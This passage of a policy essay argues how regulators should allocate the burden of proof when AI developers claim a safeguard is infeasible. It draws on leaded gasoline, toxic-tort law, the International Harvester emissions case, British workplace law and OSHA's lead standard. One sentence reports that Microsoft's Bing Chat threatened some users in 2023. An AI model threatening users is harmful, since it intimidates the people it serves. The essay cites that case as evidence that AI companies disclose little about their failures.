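Lead was also a known poison. Edsall could cite a century of illness among workers, while the catastrophes that worry AI's critics have no comparable record, and Anthropic could not tell from its own tests for biological weapons risk whether the risk was high or low. Critics of lead had much better evidence and still could not meet their burden of proof for half a century, so critics of AI would probably do worse under the same rule. But the case for keeping a product off the market until its maker proves it safe is also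 weaker for AI than it was for leaded gasoline, because everyone already knew that lead was toxic.

Unlike Ethyl and its owners, who denied that their fuel endangered the public, several leading AI developers say openly that their products could be very dangerous, and some ask for binding rules. A regulator may therefore spend less time arguing with them about whether a hazard exists and more about whether a particular safeguard is possible.

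The history of leaded gasoline is least helpful for judging whether an untried safeguard is feasible. An official in 1925 could have disproved Midgley's claim that lead had no substitute, because a substitute fuel was on sale in Baltimore. SL5, the security standard for model weights, has no working example to check. The lead industry's false claim is no evidence that a claim about an untried safeguard is false.

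Replacing lead also caused problems. In the 1980s and 1990s refiners turned to the additive MTBE, which was fairly cheap and reduced smog. By the end of the 1990s it had leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks and polluted groundwater across the country, as McGarity (2019) describes in *MTBE*. The Clean Air Act already required the EPA to find, before banning an additive, that the likely replacement would not endanger the public as much or more.

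## Deciding who must prove what, and how strongly

The Kehoe rule put both the burden of production and the burden of persuasion on critics of leaded gasoline. A regulator who hears an infeasibility claim from an AI developer can split the two, requiring the developer to produce the evidence even if the regulator has to do the persuading. Who should bear the burden of production depends mostly on who has or could get the information. The burden of persuasion and the standard of proof depend on whether wrongly accepting the claim or wrongly rejecting it would do more damage.

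### Who has the evidence, and who could get it

Developers usually know more than regulators about their own systems. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) point out that AI expertise is concentrated in the companies, that developers learn about new models first, and that some of their knowledge is hard to pass on even when a law requires them to share it. They conclude that it is more efficient to make developers work out which safety practices are adequate.

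That argument applies only to facts the developer has. In the SL5 example, the developer knows its own network and what its suppliers charge, but security agencies know more about what the best attackers can do, and only the government can say whether it would help. A developer should not lose because it failed to produce secret government information. The regulator can instead give each side the burden of production for the facts that side can obtain.

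The cost of producing evidence also matters. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, a study of American injury law, reports that testing one chemical for its potential to cause cancer and birth defects cost $300,000 to $700,000 in 1982. A manufacturer can spread that cost over its sales, while a sick customer would have to pay it before knowing whether they had a case. But rivals who sell the same chemical also benefit from the results without paying for them. Wagner would therefore let manufacturers pool their research or buy it from one another, but not cite someone else's study without paying.

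Pooling also helps with the objection that small firms cannot afford to prove anything, as does requiring less proof from them. The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, identified 33 laboratory tests for toxic chemicals, but it thought 11 could be enough where few people would be exposed, and one or two for a first screening. Buhl and colleagues expect the problem to be limited in frontier AI because only a few rich companies can afford to build the most capable models, but they are unsure how long that will last. If smaller firms start building such models, they could submit a record of what they tried and the prices suppliers quoted, and leave the large studies to the large developers.

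### Who gains from ignorance

A firm may lack evidence because it chose not to look for it. In a lawsuit over a toxic product, the injured person must produce scientific evidence that the product caused the illness, and Wagner argues that this rule rewards manufacturers for ignorance. A company that runs no long-term tests can usually avoid liability, because nobody else is likely to run them. Testing may reveal a risk and so supply the evidence for a lawsuit, and a company that finds no risk gets no reliable immunity from the courts. Customers do little to correct this, since they seem to assume that products are safe whether or not anyone has tested them. Managers can expect to have changed jobs long before any illness appears.

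The testing record fits this account. In 1984 the National Research Council found no toxicity information for about 80 percent of the 48,523 unregulated chemicals in commerce. The figure was 38 percent for pesticides and 25 percent for drugs, which manufacturers generally have to test before sale. Drugs differ from industrial chemicals in many ways besides the law, so the gap does not measure the law's effect exactly. But chemicals produced in large volumes had no better test records than the rest, so it is unlikely that manufacturers were concentrating their testing on the products that reached the most people.

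Wagner distinguishes uncertainty that more testing could resolve from uncertainty that no available experiment could, and would hold manufacturers responsible only for the first kind. A court would presume that a product caused the plaintiff's harm if the company had not published basic safety research and the plaintiff had ordinary exposure to the product and a serious illness it might plausibly cause. The company could rebut this presumption. A company that had run a comprehensive set of tests and found its product safe would be immune from suit. Ideally, manufacturers would get five to ten years' notice of the change.

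At least one court had already reasoned in a similar way. In *Elam v. Alcolac* (1988), a Missouri appeals court ruled for people who blamed their injuries on eight years of chemical releases from a factory, although they could not show which chemicals had reached them or in what amounts. The company had ignored regulations requiring it to monitor and report its releases, and the court held that the company's own conduct had made that proof impossible.

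An AI developer that has never tried to build a safeguard can truthfully say it knows of no way to build one. If that satisfies the burden of production, the developer is better off not trying. The burden therefore has to include a duty to look for safeguards. In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, Wagner (2022) proposes a similar duty for companies that may be causing widespread harm, which would have to investigate what they deliberately do not know as well as disclose what they already know. Voluntary investigation is a poor substitute. Wagner (2004) argues that existing laws penalise firms with additional regulation when they assess the harm they might be causing, and that when the stakes are high, firms also pay to discredit public research.

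### What silence tells a regulator

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed, in separate papers, why a seller with private information may reveal it even if no law requires disclosure. Their reasoning also applies to infeasibility claims. Suppose ten developers each claim that a measure is infeasible. The first has evidence that scores 10 points, the second 20, and so on up to 100. The regulator cannot see a developer's evidence unless the developer shows it, but can check anything it is shown.

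If all ten developers stay silent, the regulator can only assume that each has the average, 55 points. The five developers with more than 55 would do better to show their evidence, so they do. The silent developers now average 30, so those with 40 and 50 points show theirs too. That lowers the average to 20, so the developer with 30 points follows, and then the one with 20. Only the developer with the weakest evidence is still silent, and the regulator can infer from the silence that its evidence is weak. A regulator who announces that it will treat unsupported claims as weak can therefore expect firms with good evidence to produce it.

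The argument fails if a developer might have an innocent reason for silence. Suppose we add ten developers who have no evidence because they never investigated, and whose claims would be worth 55 points on average if they had. Their silence raises the average for the silent group, so developers with weaker claims can benefit from staying silent too. The process now stops with the developers at 10, 20, 30 and 40 points still silent, and the regulator assumes about 46 points for everyone who shows nothing. A duty to investigate would remove this protection, because a developer could no longer explain its silence by saying it had never looked.

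Developers may also withhold evidence because disclosing it could harm them. A full account of how a developer protects its model weights would help a thief, and a frank account of a safeguard's weaknesses might help a plaintiff. Regulators could read the full documents in confidence while the public gets redacted versions, as Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) propose in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. That protects secrets from thieves and rivals, but not necessarily from a court. The argument also assumes a sceptical audience that can check the evidence. Wagner's customers trusted untested products, so manufacturers had no reason to disclose anything.

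### Proving a negative

A developer that has to prove infeasibility can object that nobody can prove a negative. Wagner gives an extreme example from the legal scholar Thomas McGarity. To establish with 95 percent confidence that a substance causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, a laboratory would have to feed it to three million animals and keep another three million for comparison. Leaving aside cancers with other causes, if the true rate were one in a million, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* animals would be (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *n* is about three million.

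Proposals to make AI developers prove safety face the same statistical problem. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) suggests that regulators set a maximum for each kind of risk and make developers show that they are below it. Its illustrative maximum for a major threat from AI-enabled biological weapons is 1 in 100,000. Establishing a failure rate that low through testing alone would take about 300,000 independent trials without a failure, and nobody can run such trials for a global catastrophe. The developer would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as what the model can do and how its safeguards perform. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that few formal guarantees of safety exist for frontier models.

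An infeasibility claim is also a negative claim, but if it covers only known methods, as in the shutdown example, the developer can meet its burden by documenting a competent search. After that, anyone who still believes the measure is feasible should have to name a method.

### Which mistake costs more

The regulator may still be unsure after both sides have presented all the evidence they can. The burden of persuasion then decides the outcome, and a sensible way to assign it is to compare the two possible mistakes. A federal appeals court did this in 1973 in *International Harvester*, a case about car exhaust.

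Let *p* now be the probability that the measure is feasible (in the SL5 example it was the probability that the measure was out of reach). Let *H* be the loss if the regulator excuses a developer from a workable measure, minus what the measure would have cost. Let *K* be the loss if the regulator requires an unworkable one.

| | Measure is feasible (probability *p*) | Measure is not feasible (probability 1 − *p*) |
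|---|---|---|
| Regulator requires it | No error | Loss of *K* |
| Regulator excuses it | Loss of *H* | No error |

Requiring the measure has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*K*, and excusing it has an expected loss of *pH*. Requiring it is the better choice when (1 − *p*)*K* is less than *pH*. Adding *pK* to both sides gives *K* < *p*(*H* + *K*), so the regulator should require the measure when:

> *p* > *K* / (*H* + *K*)

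Suppose *H* is $450 million and *K* is $50 million. The threshold is then 50/500, or 0.1. If the regulator puts *p* at 0.3, requiring the measure has an expected loss of $35 million and excusing it has an expected loss of $135 million. The regulator should therefore require the measure even though it is probably unworkable.

If the values are reversed, so that *H* is 50 and *K* is 450, the threshold rises to 0.9. With *p* at 0.3, the expected loss is 315 from requiring the measure and 15 from excusing it. With *p* at 0.8, the losses are 90 and 40, so the regulator should excuse the measure even though it is probably feasible.

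A threshold of 0.1 means the developer must prove infeasibility to a standard of 0.9, while a threshold of 0.9 means the regulator must prove feasibility to that same standard. If *H* and *K* are equal, the threshold is 0.5. The rule can favour either side, depending on *H* and *K*.

High stakes alone do not settle the question. *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) makes this point about criminal trials, where lawyers often defend a strict standard by citing the seriousness of a wrongful conviction. Wrongful acquittals are also worse in serious cases, and if *H* and *K* both rise tenfold, the threshold stays the same.

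Doubts about whether the harm is real, such as the objection that AI catastrophe is speculative, lower *H*. The claim that a safeguard cannot be built concerns *p* instead. If a measure would prevent a $9 billion loss that has a 5 percent chance of happening, *H* is $450 million, ignoring the measure's own cost. If the chance is only half a percent, *H* falls to $45 million and the threshold rises from 0.1 to about 0.53.

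A regulator will rarely know *H* precisely, but may not need to. If *p* is 0.3 and *K* is $50 million, requiring the measure is the better choice whenever *H* exceeds about $117 million (0.7 × 50 ÷ 0.3). Judging whether a loss is above or below that figure is easier than estimating its size.

Opponents of AI regulation often object that it gives up sure benefits to avoid uncertain harm. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, discuss a version of this objection by the legal scholar John McGinnis, who contrasts the "certainty of substantial benefits" with the lack of consensus about existential risk. Lost benefits count toward *K* only to the extent that the requirement would delay them. *K* could be very large if an order keeps a useful model off the market until the developer meets an impossible requirement, but probably not if the order only requires better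 records.

Very large values of *H* cause the opposite problem. If *H* is $500 billion and *K* is $50 million, the threshold is about 0.0001, and the regulator would have to require almost any proposed safeguard. But *K* has to include the protection lost when engineers spend a year on an unworkable safeguard instead of a workable one. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advise regulators to build in safety margins and to err on the side of safety when data are scarce. The formula supports that advice if *H* is larger than *K* when *K* is counted in full.

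### How the threshold changes what firms do

Kaplow's larger objection to fixed probability thresholds is that they don't account for how people behave when they know the threshold. Kaplow finds little reason for the usual more-likely-than-not standard beyond the lack of an obvious alternative. When a court imposes liability for past conduct, a lower standard deters more harmful acts but also discourages harmless ones, which Kaplow calls chilling. The best standard balances those effects, and it may bear little relation to the probability that a particular defendant is liable.

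For decisions about future conduct, such as whether to grant a licence, Kaplow recommends weighing probabilities and consequences as a doctor would before surgery. The resulting comparison is much like the formula above. But some decisions are mixed, because they control future conduct and people also change their behaviour in anticipation of them.

The formula treats *p*, the probability that a safety measure is feasible, as fixed, but the developer can influence it. Suppose the regulator requires the measure only if *p* is at least 0.9. Current evidence puts *p* at 0.4, so the regulator excuses the developer. If the developer's engineers then find a promising method and *p* rises to 0.95, the developer has to pay for the measure, which gives it a good reason to stop looking. With a threshold of 0.1, the developer has to adopt the measure at either value of *p* and gains by finding the cheapest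 way to do it.

This is a reason to set the threshold lower than *H* and *K* alone would suggest. Chilling is a reason to set it higher, since a company that expects orders it cannot meet may abandon a useful product or never start it. Both effects are hard to measure, so the formula is only a starting point for choosing a threshold.

The threshold also affects who makes a claim. Kaplow notes that the mix of cases before a tribunal depends on the rules it applies. If a regulator excuses nearly every firm that reports difficulty, firms that could comply will also ask to be excused, and the average claim will become less credible.

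### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he called for risk management "rooted in science and fact." The same year, 17 researchers, including Rishi Bommasani, argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy." Casper and colleagues reply that setting the standard too high can prevent the evidence from ever appearing.

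Casper and colleagues argue in part that the existing evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, Microsoft worked on the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are hard to study in a laboratory, and there is no data on disasters that have not happened. Technology companies also employ or fund many of the researchers. Casper and colleagues cite legal advice that warns companies against writing down dangers that an opposing lawyer might find, which is the same incentive Wagner described for chemical manufacturers.

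They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but say it is a reason to adopt process rules, which would produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals, most of which involve documentation. Two that bear directly on infeasibility claims would require developers to document their security measures and any procedures for shutting down the models they control.

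This is a strong case for giving developers the burden of production. It is much less helpful in deciding who should lose when doubt remains, and the concession about substantive rules means that a regulator could still bear the burden of persuasion.

The historical part of the argument is weaker. Casper and colleagues cite tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, where industries asked for more evidence in order to delay regulation. They ask readers to guess which of three quotations comes from the AI debate rather than from defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels. The similar wording proves little, because people with sound objections also ask for more evidence. Casper and colleagues also note that five of the 17 researchers had undisclosed ties to industry. Readers should know about those ties, but the ties do not show that the researchers' argument is wrong. The two groups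 also agree on a good deal. Both call for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, though Casper and colleagues complain that Bommasani's group did not say what regulators should do about them.

Casper and colleagues respond to the objection that their goals would burden developers by saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already committed publicly to the most demanding ones, such as risk assessments. That is a good answer to those three companies, but a smaller firm that made no such commitment could fairly ask for lighter duties. Casper and colleagues also accept that the evidence might lead to stricter rules later, and say a democratic society should be free to act on what it learns. But a company that expects stricter rules has more reason to keep poor records, so someone outside it would have to check those records.

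### Presuming that a system is unsafe

Safety-case proposals also give developers the burden of persuasion. The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe unless the developer argues convincingly that it is safe enough. According to Buhl and colleagues, regulators of nuclear power, petrochemical plants and railways commonly use safety cases, and must approve one before they license a facility. Wasil and colleagues also draw on nuclear power, where designers must show that the expected rate of damage to a reactor's core is less than once in 10,000 years.

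Proving that a system is safe is different from proving that a safeguard is infeasible. A safety case lets a developer choose its own methods. If it cannot build one safeguard, it can rely on another, and the regulator may never have to decide whether the missing one was feasible. If the developer says that no combination of safeguards would make its system safe enough, it has given a reason not to deploy the system.

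Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective, and that critics say they can create false assurance. In 2024 nobody knew how to assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous capabilities. If that is still true when such systems arrive, a strict presumption would block safe systems along with dangerous ones, so *K* has to include the lost benefits of the safe ones. Buhl and colleagues describe a milder first step, in which developers submit safety cases but the regulator has no power to block a release. That would impose only a burden of production while regulators learn how to review the documents.

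Druzin and colleagues base a similar presumption on the precautionary principle in international law. Under the principle as stated in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. They argue that states should not let developers market AI products until the possible adverse effects are fully understood. They cite Judge Christopher Weeramantry's dissent in a 1995 International Court of Justice case over French nuclear tests, in which he reasoned that the party threatening the damage may hold most of the information about it. They also cite a 1992 treaty that required states wanting to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive waste in the North-East Atlantic to report studies showing that the dumping would be harmless.

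The burden-shifting interpretation of the precautionary principle is weak as an account of existing law. Druzin and colleagues concede that it has not yet received enough international support, and they note that the International Court of Justice rejected a reversal of the burden in the 2010 *Pulp Mills* case. On a less demanding reading, the principle allows states to restrict a risky product but does not require them to make its seller prove it safe.

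The policy argument is better, but a requirement of full understanding is about as demanding as the proof beyond doubt that some doctors wanted for leaded gasoline in 1925. Weeramantry's reasoning supports making a developer produce what it knows, but does not show that the developer should lose whenever doubt remains. The Rio Declaration's wording also covers only cost-effective measures, so a developer could still argue that a measure costs too much.

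Cass Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary principle can be paralysing because it forbids both regulation and inaction. But Druzin and colleagues point out that he makes an exception for potential catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability, and favours a large margin of safety against them. In such cases a regulator cannot calculate *H* and has to ask how large *H* would need to be to justify the measure.

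### The case for legal restraint

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that new technologies since the printing press have inspired wonder, then fear, then legislation. He also argues that general law, such as tort and contract law, can deal with most of what AI will bring. His examples of past alarm include comic books, radio and video games. They are useful to compare with leaded gasoline and tobacco, but Dickinson also chose his examples to support an argument.

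Dickinson doubts that regulators can gather the scattered, fast-changing knowledge that good technical rules require, and warns that premature rules may lock in early designs. This is a good reason not to let an agency dictate the details of a safeguard. It is also a reason to make developers produce evidence, since they have much of the knowledge the agency lacks.

Relying on general law would still mean deciding who must prove what. In a tort case, the plaintiff normally has to prove causation, a rule that Wagner says rewards manufacturers for not testing. Courts could gradually change this rule by adopting the presumption Wagner proposes, without a new statute or agency. Until they do, general law leaves much of the burden on the people with the least access to the evidence.

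Dickinson's doubts about regulators are harder to answer. He warns that large technology companies may shape the rules meant to constrain them, and that governments may enforce those rules selectively. If developers have the burden of persuasion, an official who wants to punish a disfavoured company need only remain unconvinced. But an agency that has the burden and employs few engineers will lose cases it should win.

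Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators publish guidance on how they review safety cases, explain individual decisions and submit to audits. A regulator could also publish its estimates of *H* and *K* for each kind of measure before any company asks for relief. A court could then check whether the regulator had required one developer to prove infeasibility to a standard of 0.9 and another only to 0.5.

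## How courts and statutes have divided the burden over feasibility

Legislatures and courts decided who must prove feasibility long before AI developers raised the question. They reached four different answers, one each for carmakers that wanted more time, employers on trial for unsafe workplaces, lead smelters, and sellers of toxic pigments.

### The carmakers' request for another year

In 1970, Congress ordered carmakers to cut hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions from new cars to at least 90 percent below the 1970 limits by the 1975 model year. Nobody knew whether this was feasible. The rule was technology-forcing, meaning that it required more than firms could already do so that they would have to develop the means to comply. Congress had reason to think carmakers needed pressure. The Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare had testified in 1967 that emission control "tended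 to meander along" until regulation spurred it, and in 1969 the Justice Department had sued the four largest manufacturers for conspiring to delay the equipment.

Congress also added what one senator called a "realistic escape hatch". The head of the EPA could suspend the limits for one year, but only after finding that:

- the suspension was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare;
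- the firms had made all good-faith efforts to comply;
- the applicant "has established" that effective technology was not available, or had not been available for long enough;
- neither a study by the National Academy of Sciences nor any other information indicated that the technology was available.

The words "has established" put the burden of persuasion on the carmakers. Volvo, International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors applied in the spring of 1972. The law gave the EPA 60 days to decide, and in May its administrator, William Ruckelshaus, refused all five. All but Volvo went to court, and the D.C. Circuit decided their case in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973).

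### Five hundred cars and a prediction

The evidence came from 500 test cars, 384 run by carmakers and 116 by companies that made catalysts and other emission controls. To comply, a car had to emit no more than 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile for 50,000 miles. One car, Chrysler's number 333, had met both limits in a test, though it counted as a success only because the EPA left out some high readings that the agency blamed on engine malfunctions. None of the cars had gone 50,000 miles.

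Ruckelshaus thought the companies' data were poor because the companies had used different test procedures, adjusted engines without explaining why, and seldom repeated a test that went badly. So the EPA used the data to predict how a 1975 car would perform. It multiplied a car's emissions at 4,000 miles, when the engine had settled down, by a deterioration factor to estimate emissions at 50,000 miles.

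It also raised the figures to allow for traces of lead in gasoline, since many companies had tested with lead-free fuel, and raised them again because production cars might not match the prototypes. It lowered them for companies that had cut nitrogen oxides more than the law required, since doing so increases the other two pollutants. It lowered them further by assuming that owners would replace the catalytic converter once, which no company had done in its tests.

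Car 333 shows how much these choices affected the predictions. The EPA put the car's hydrocarbon emissions, with a little lead in the fuel, at 0.27 grams per mile at 4,000 miles and its deterioration factor at 0.67. Multiplying the two gave a prediction of about 0.18 grams per mile at 50,000 miles, less than half the limit. A factor below 1 means that the exhaust gets cleaner as the car ages. The National Academy of Sciences had used a factor of 2.5, which would put the same car at about 0.68 grams, well over the limit. The EPA also used factors below 1 for Ford's cars and never explained why those cars would not deteriorate.

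General Motors had concentrated on a different kind of catalyst, so none of its cars had the system the EPA considered best. The agency took the emissions of a General Motors car without a converter and calculated how much would remain if the car had a converter that other companies, mainly Ford, had tested on their own cars.

### What each side had to show

The court first rejected the carmakers' broadest argument, that "available" meant available on the day they applied. The carmakers had about two years before production began and could keep improving their designs for much of that time, so the EPA was entitled to predict what they would achieve.

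The carmakers had to produce the test data because they were the ones who had it. They did, and the data showed that no car had stayed within the limits for 50,000 miles.

The EPA also argued that, even if its predictions were unreliable, the companies had not given it enough evidence to find in their favour. The court replied that this came close to requiring proof beyond a reasonable doubt, when the companies only had to show that the technology was more likely than not to be unavailable. They had handed over all the data that existed, and the agency had neither asked for more nor accused them of bad faith.

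The EPA had to show that its prediction was reliable. Because the agency had designed the prediction method and knew most about it, the court applied the same principle to the agency that it had applied to the carmakers' data. The EPA's duty was lighter than a party's in an ordinary civil trial, since it had to give "a reasoned presentation" of the method's reliability.

The EPA had not done so. It based its forecast for the three big companies on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical General Motors car. The academy had used 55 vehicles to recommend an interim limit and put the margin of error in the manufacturers' data at 20 to 30 percent in either direction, but the EPA gave no margin of error. The agency argued that one working light bulb is enough to prove the principle of electric light, and the court answered that nobody had yet seen one work. The academy had also concluded that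 the technology was not available, although it thought the larger manufacturers might succeed if they could replace converters, get nearly lead-free fuel and average emissions across their production cars.

The imaginary General Motors car is the part of the case most relevant to AI. A regulator that wanted to order a monitoring system for one developer's model because the system worked on another's would be making the same kind of inference. Under this ruling, it would have to explain why the result should carry over.

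The court was inclined to agree with the EPA that technology can be available even if some models disappear, provided that carmakers can still meet the basic demand for new cars. By the same reasoning, an AI developer would not prove a safeguard infeasible by showing that it would have to withdraw one of its products. But the court said the EPA had to check whether the carmakers could retool fast enough to meet the basic demand for new cars, which the agency had never done.

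The court also did not order a suspension. A carmaker needed to prove more than infeasibility to get the extra year, and the EPA had not yet decided whether the companies had acted in good faith or whether a delay served the public interest, so the court sent the case back to the agency.

### Was a wrongful refusal really the worse mistake?

George Allen, an EPA official who sat on the hearing panel, thought it would be worse to suspend limits that firms could have met than to wrongly refuse a suspension. He said the first mistake probably couldn't be corrected, because companies would rely on the suspension and by 1975 it would be too late to withdraw it. If the EPA wrongly refused, firms could apply again and the agency could relax the limits.

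The court came to the opposite conclusion. The academy expected a one-year delay to have a small effect on total pollution, because 1974 cars would already emit 80 percent less hydrocarbon and 69 percent less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled ones. The new systems would add about $214 to the cost of a car, might reduce fuel economy by up to 12 percent, and could make engines stall in the cold. If buyers kept their old cars instead, the stricter limits might increase pollution.

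The court weighed this against the economic damage from a wrongful refusal. One senator estimated that one in seven American jobs depended on car production. The judges accepted that the government would never shut the industry down, and worried more about Ford, which was ahead of General Motors in preparing to meet the limits. If General Motors failed to meet them in 1974, the EPA would probably relax them to whatever General Motors could manage. Ford would already have tooled up for the stricter limits and would be selling cars that cost more and drove worse than its rival's. Allen's remedy would therefore hurt the company that had done the most to comply.

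This is a good answer to Allen, but only if the delay is short. The court stressed that the suspension could last only a year and that the 1976 limits were absolute. It also noted that the EPA could set interim limits. Ford had offered, on certain conditions, to meet 1.6 grams of hydrocarbons and 19 grams of carbon monoxide, about half of what the 1974 rules allowed. Under such limits, a wrongful suspension would lose only part of the benefit for one year. This reasoning would not justify an indefinite exemption, or a delay during which a single accident could cause irreversible harm.

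The court gave less attention to how a suspension affects firms' incentives. General Motors was behind partly because it had chosen the wrong catalyst. If a company expects an extension whenever it falls behind, it has less reason to keep up, and a better-prepared rival loses the reward for being early. In a footnote, the judges considered requiring the company that was behind to build some of its cars to the leader's standard, but they doubted that Congress had intended anything so complicated.

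The standard the court chose also does not fully follow from its reasoning. If a wrongful refusal is the worse error, then under the error-cost formula the agency must be more than 50 percent confident of feasibility before it refuses. The carmakers should therefore have been able to win without showing that infeasibility was more likely than not. The court used the difference in harm between the two errors only to reject a stricter standard and to make the EPA defend its method.

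Chief Judge David Bazelon, who agreed with the result, wrote that he did not fully understand why the majority had dealt with the public interest through the burden of proof. He would have treated it as a separate ground for suspension. He also doubted that judges could evaluate the engineering, and wanted the EPA to let opponents challenge its method before the agency decided. The timing supports his objection to the procedure, because the EPA published its technical analysis in July 1972, more than two months after refusing the applications, and the companies could first challenge it only in court. A regulator that shows developers its forecast before issuing an order may find mistakes much sooner.

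### Making the accused prove it

British law is firmer in placing the burden on the company. Many duties under its workplace safety law require an employer to do what is "reasonably practicable". When someone is charged with breaching such a duty, section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* makes it "for the accused to prove" that doing more was not reasonably practicable. The same rule covers duties to do what is "practicable" and to use the "best practicable means".

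Liability Risk and Insurance's *Defence of reasonable practicability* summarises a ruling on how the burden of proof works at trial. The prosecution must prove only that conditions at work created a risk of injury. It does not have to identify a specific breach. The employer must then prove the defence. Suppose prosecutors show that workers could reach a moving blade, and the employer says that no guard would fit the machine. If the jury cannot decide whether a guard was practicable, it must convict, whereas in most criminal trials doubt on such a point would lead to an acquittal. The employer does have a lower standard of proof than the prosecution, because under English law an accused person with this kind of burden has to show only that the point is more likely than not to be true.

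In February 1975 a member of Parliament asked the government to move the burden back to the prosecution. Harold Walker refused on the government's behalf, saying that defendants would already have considered what was practicable as part of their duty (Hansard, 1975). An employer that looked seriously for precautions therefore has the evidence it needs. Walker's answer also deals with firms that gain from ignorance, because an employer that never looked has nothing to show the jury.

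The obvious objection to section 40 is that it conflicts with the presumption of innocence. According to the law firm CMS's note *Health and safety prosecutions*, one Crown Court judge read the section narrowly and held that the accused had only to give enough evidence to raise the issue. That would have left the accused with a burden of production and returned the burden of persuasion to the prosecution. Crown Courts disagreed about this until December 2002, when the Court of Appeal upheld the full burden on the accused in *Davies v Health and Safety Executive*, which CMS discusses in *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden of proof*.

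Section 40 is harder to justify when the prosecution doesn't name the missing precaution. The accused must then show that no further step was reasonably practicable, which is close to proving an unlimited negative, a burden that can be impossible to meet. If the prosecutor names a guard, a sensor or a slower setting, the employer has a specific claim to answer. The rule's main strength is that prosecutors need to prove only a risk, so they can act before anyone is injured, whereas critics of leaded gasoline in effect had to wait for injuries.

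### First the industry, then the firm

When a limit applies to a whole industry, some firms may be able to comply while others can't, a problem that neither of these rules had to solve. In November 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety agency, lowered the limit on lead in workplace air from 200 to 50 micrograms per cubic metre. Employers had to meet the new limit by enclosing machines, improving ventilation and changing how people worked. They could use respirators in the meantime, but only until deadlines that ranged from one to ten years.

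The statute required OSHA to protect workers "to the extent feasible" without defining the phrase. Unions and companies both sued. In 1980, the D.C. Circuit upheld most of the standard in *United Steelworkers of America v. Marshall* (reported in 1981). J. Skelly Wright wrote the opinion, as he had the majority opinion in *Ethyl*.

The Lead Industries Association argued that OSHA had to prove that the limit was feasible in every workplace. Wright required OSHA to show only "a reasonable possibility that the typical firm" could develop and install controls that would meet the limit in most of its operations. OSHA could point to equipment already in use or to an idea that firms could refine before the deadline, and it did not have to say which method they should choose.

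OSHA had to estimate costs reasonably and show a reasonable likelihood that the industry would survive with its competitive structure intact, even if some marginal firms closed. Because a company might spend heavily and still miss the limit, the court also expected OSHA to show that the new controls would still reduce exposure significantly in that case.

Once OSHA had shown this, the law presumed that firms could comply, and a firm that disagreed had to prove otherwise. It could ask for a temporary variance, which is conditional permission to depart from a rule, usually for no more than a year, though renewals might extend that to three. A firm facing a penalty could also argue that the limit had proved infeasible for one of its operations or for the whole industry. If it won, it still had to install whatever controls were feasible and give workers respirators to make up the difference.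 OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to Lead* (1981) later amended the rule to fit the decision.

Wright reasoned that a court can ask less of the agency at the start if firms have a real chance of relief later. Wright also admitted that technology-forcing involves some circularity, since nobody may know whether a new method works until firms have tried it. The two-stage approach lets a regulator act on a reasonable prediction and correct it afterwards.

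Lead smelting shows how far OSHA could rely on predictions of feasibility. Smelters first sinter the ore, heating it to drive off sulphur. OSHA's consultants had found no sintering operation with less than 1,000 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air, and one plant had 14,000. They doubted that smelters could get down even to 100. OSHA relied instead on testimony from Melvin First of Harvard that proper enclosure and ventilation could make almost any lead operation safe, and on a new wet process that existed only in a laboratory.

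The court upheld the limit of 50, largely because smelters had ten years to meet it and had neglected measures as basic as vacuum sweeping. The evidence was better for the refining stage, where one plant already had levels between 50 and 100. OSHA conceded that workers would probably still need respirators at another stage, which removes a crust from the molten lead. Wright held that one difficult operation did not make the standard infeasible for the industry, but that a firm seeking relief for that operation would have less to prove.

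The court found OSHA's proof adequate for only ten industries and sent the other 38 back. The agency had treated most of those 38 as a group, reasoning that low exposures would need only simple controls, and the court wanted evidence for each industry. OSHA then found the limit feasible for all but nine of the 38 in 1981, and for eight of those nine in 1989. The ninth was foundries that cast metals other than iron and steel, where the cost would have been too high for small firms. In 1990 OSHA set a limit of 75 for foundries with fewer than 20 employees and kept 50 for the rest. Six industries challenged these later findings, and the D.C. Circuit (1991) rejected only the one for makers of brass and bronze ingots.

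Most of the infeasibility claims failed, but establishing that took more than twelve years, and the court deferred to OSHA on technical questions. Most of the employers had never surveyed their plants for the sources of lead, so OSHA discounted their claims that they could not control it. The steel industry's trade association submitted ranges of exposure without saying which plants or controls they came from. OSHA gave them little weight and used one steelmaker's raw measurements instead.

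Workers in the 38 industries had some protection during the wait. Their employers could use respirators to meet the new limit but had to meet the old limit of 200 without them. An AI regulator could similarly restrict who may use a model while arguing with the developer about a stronger safeguard.

### Making the applicant rule out alternatives

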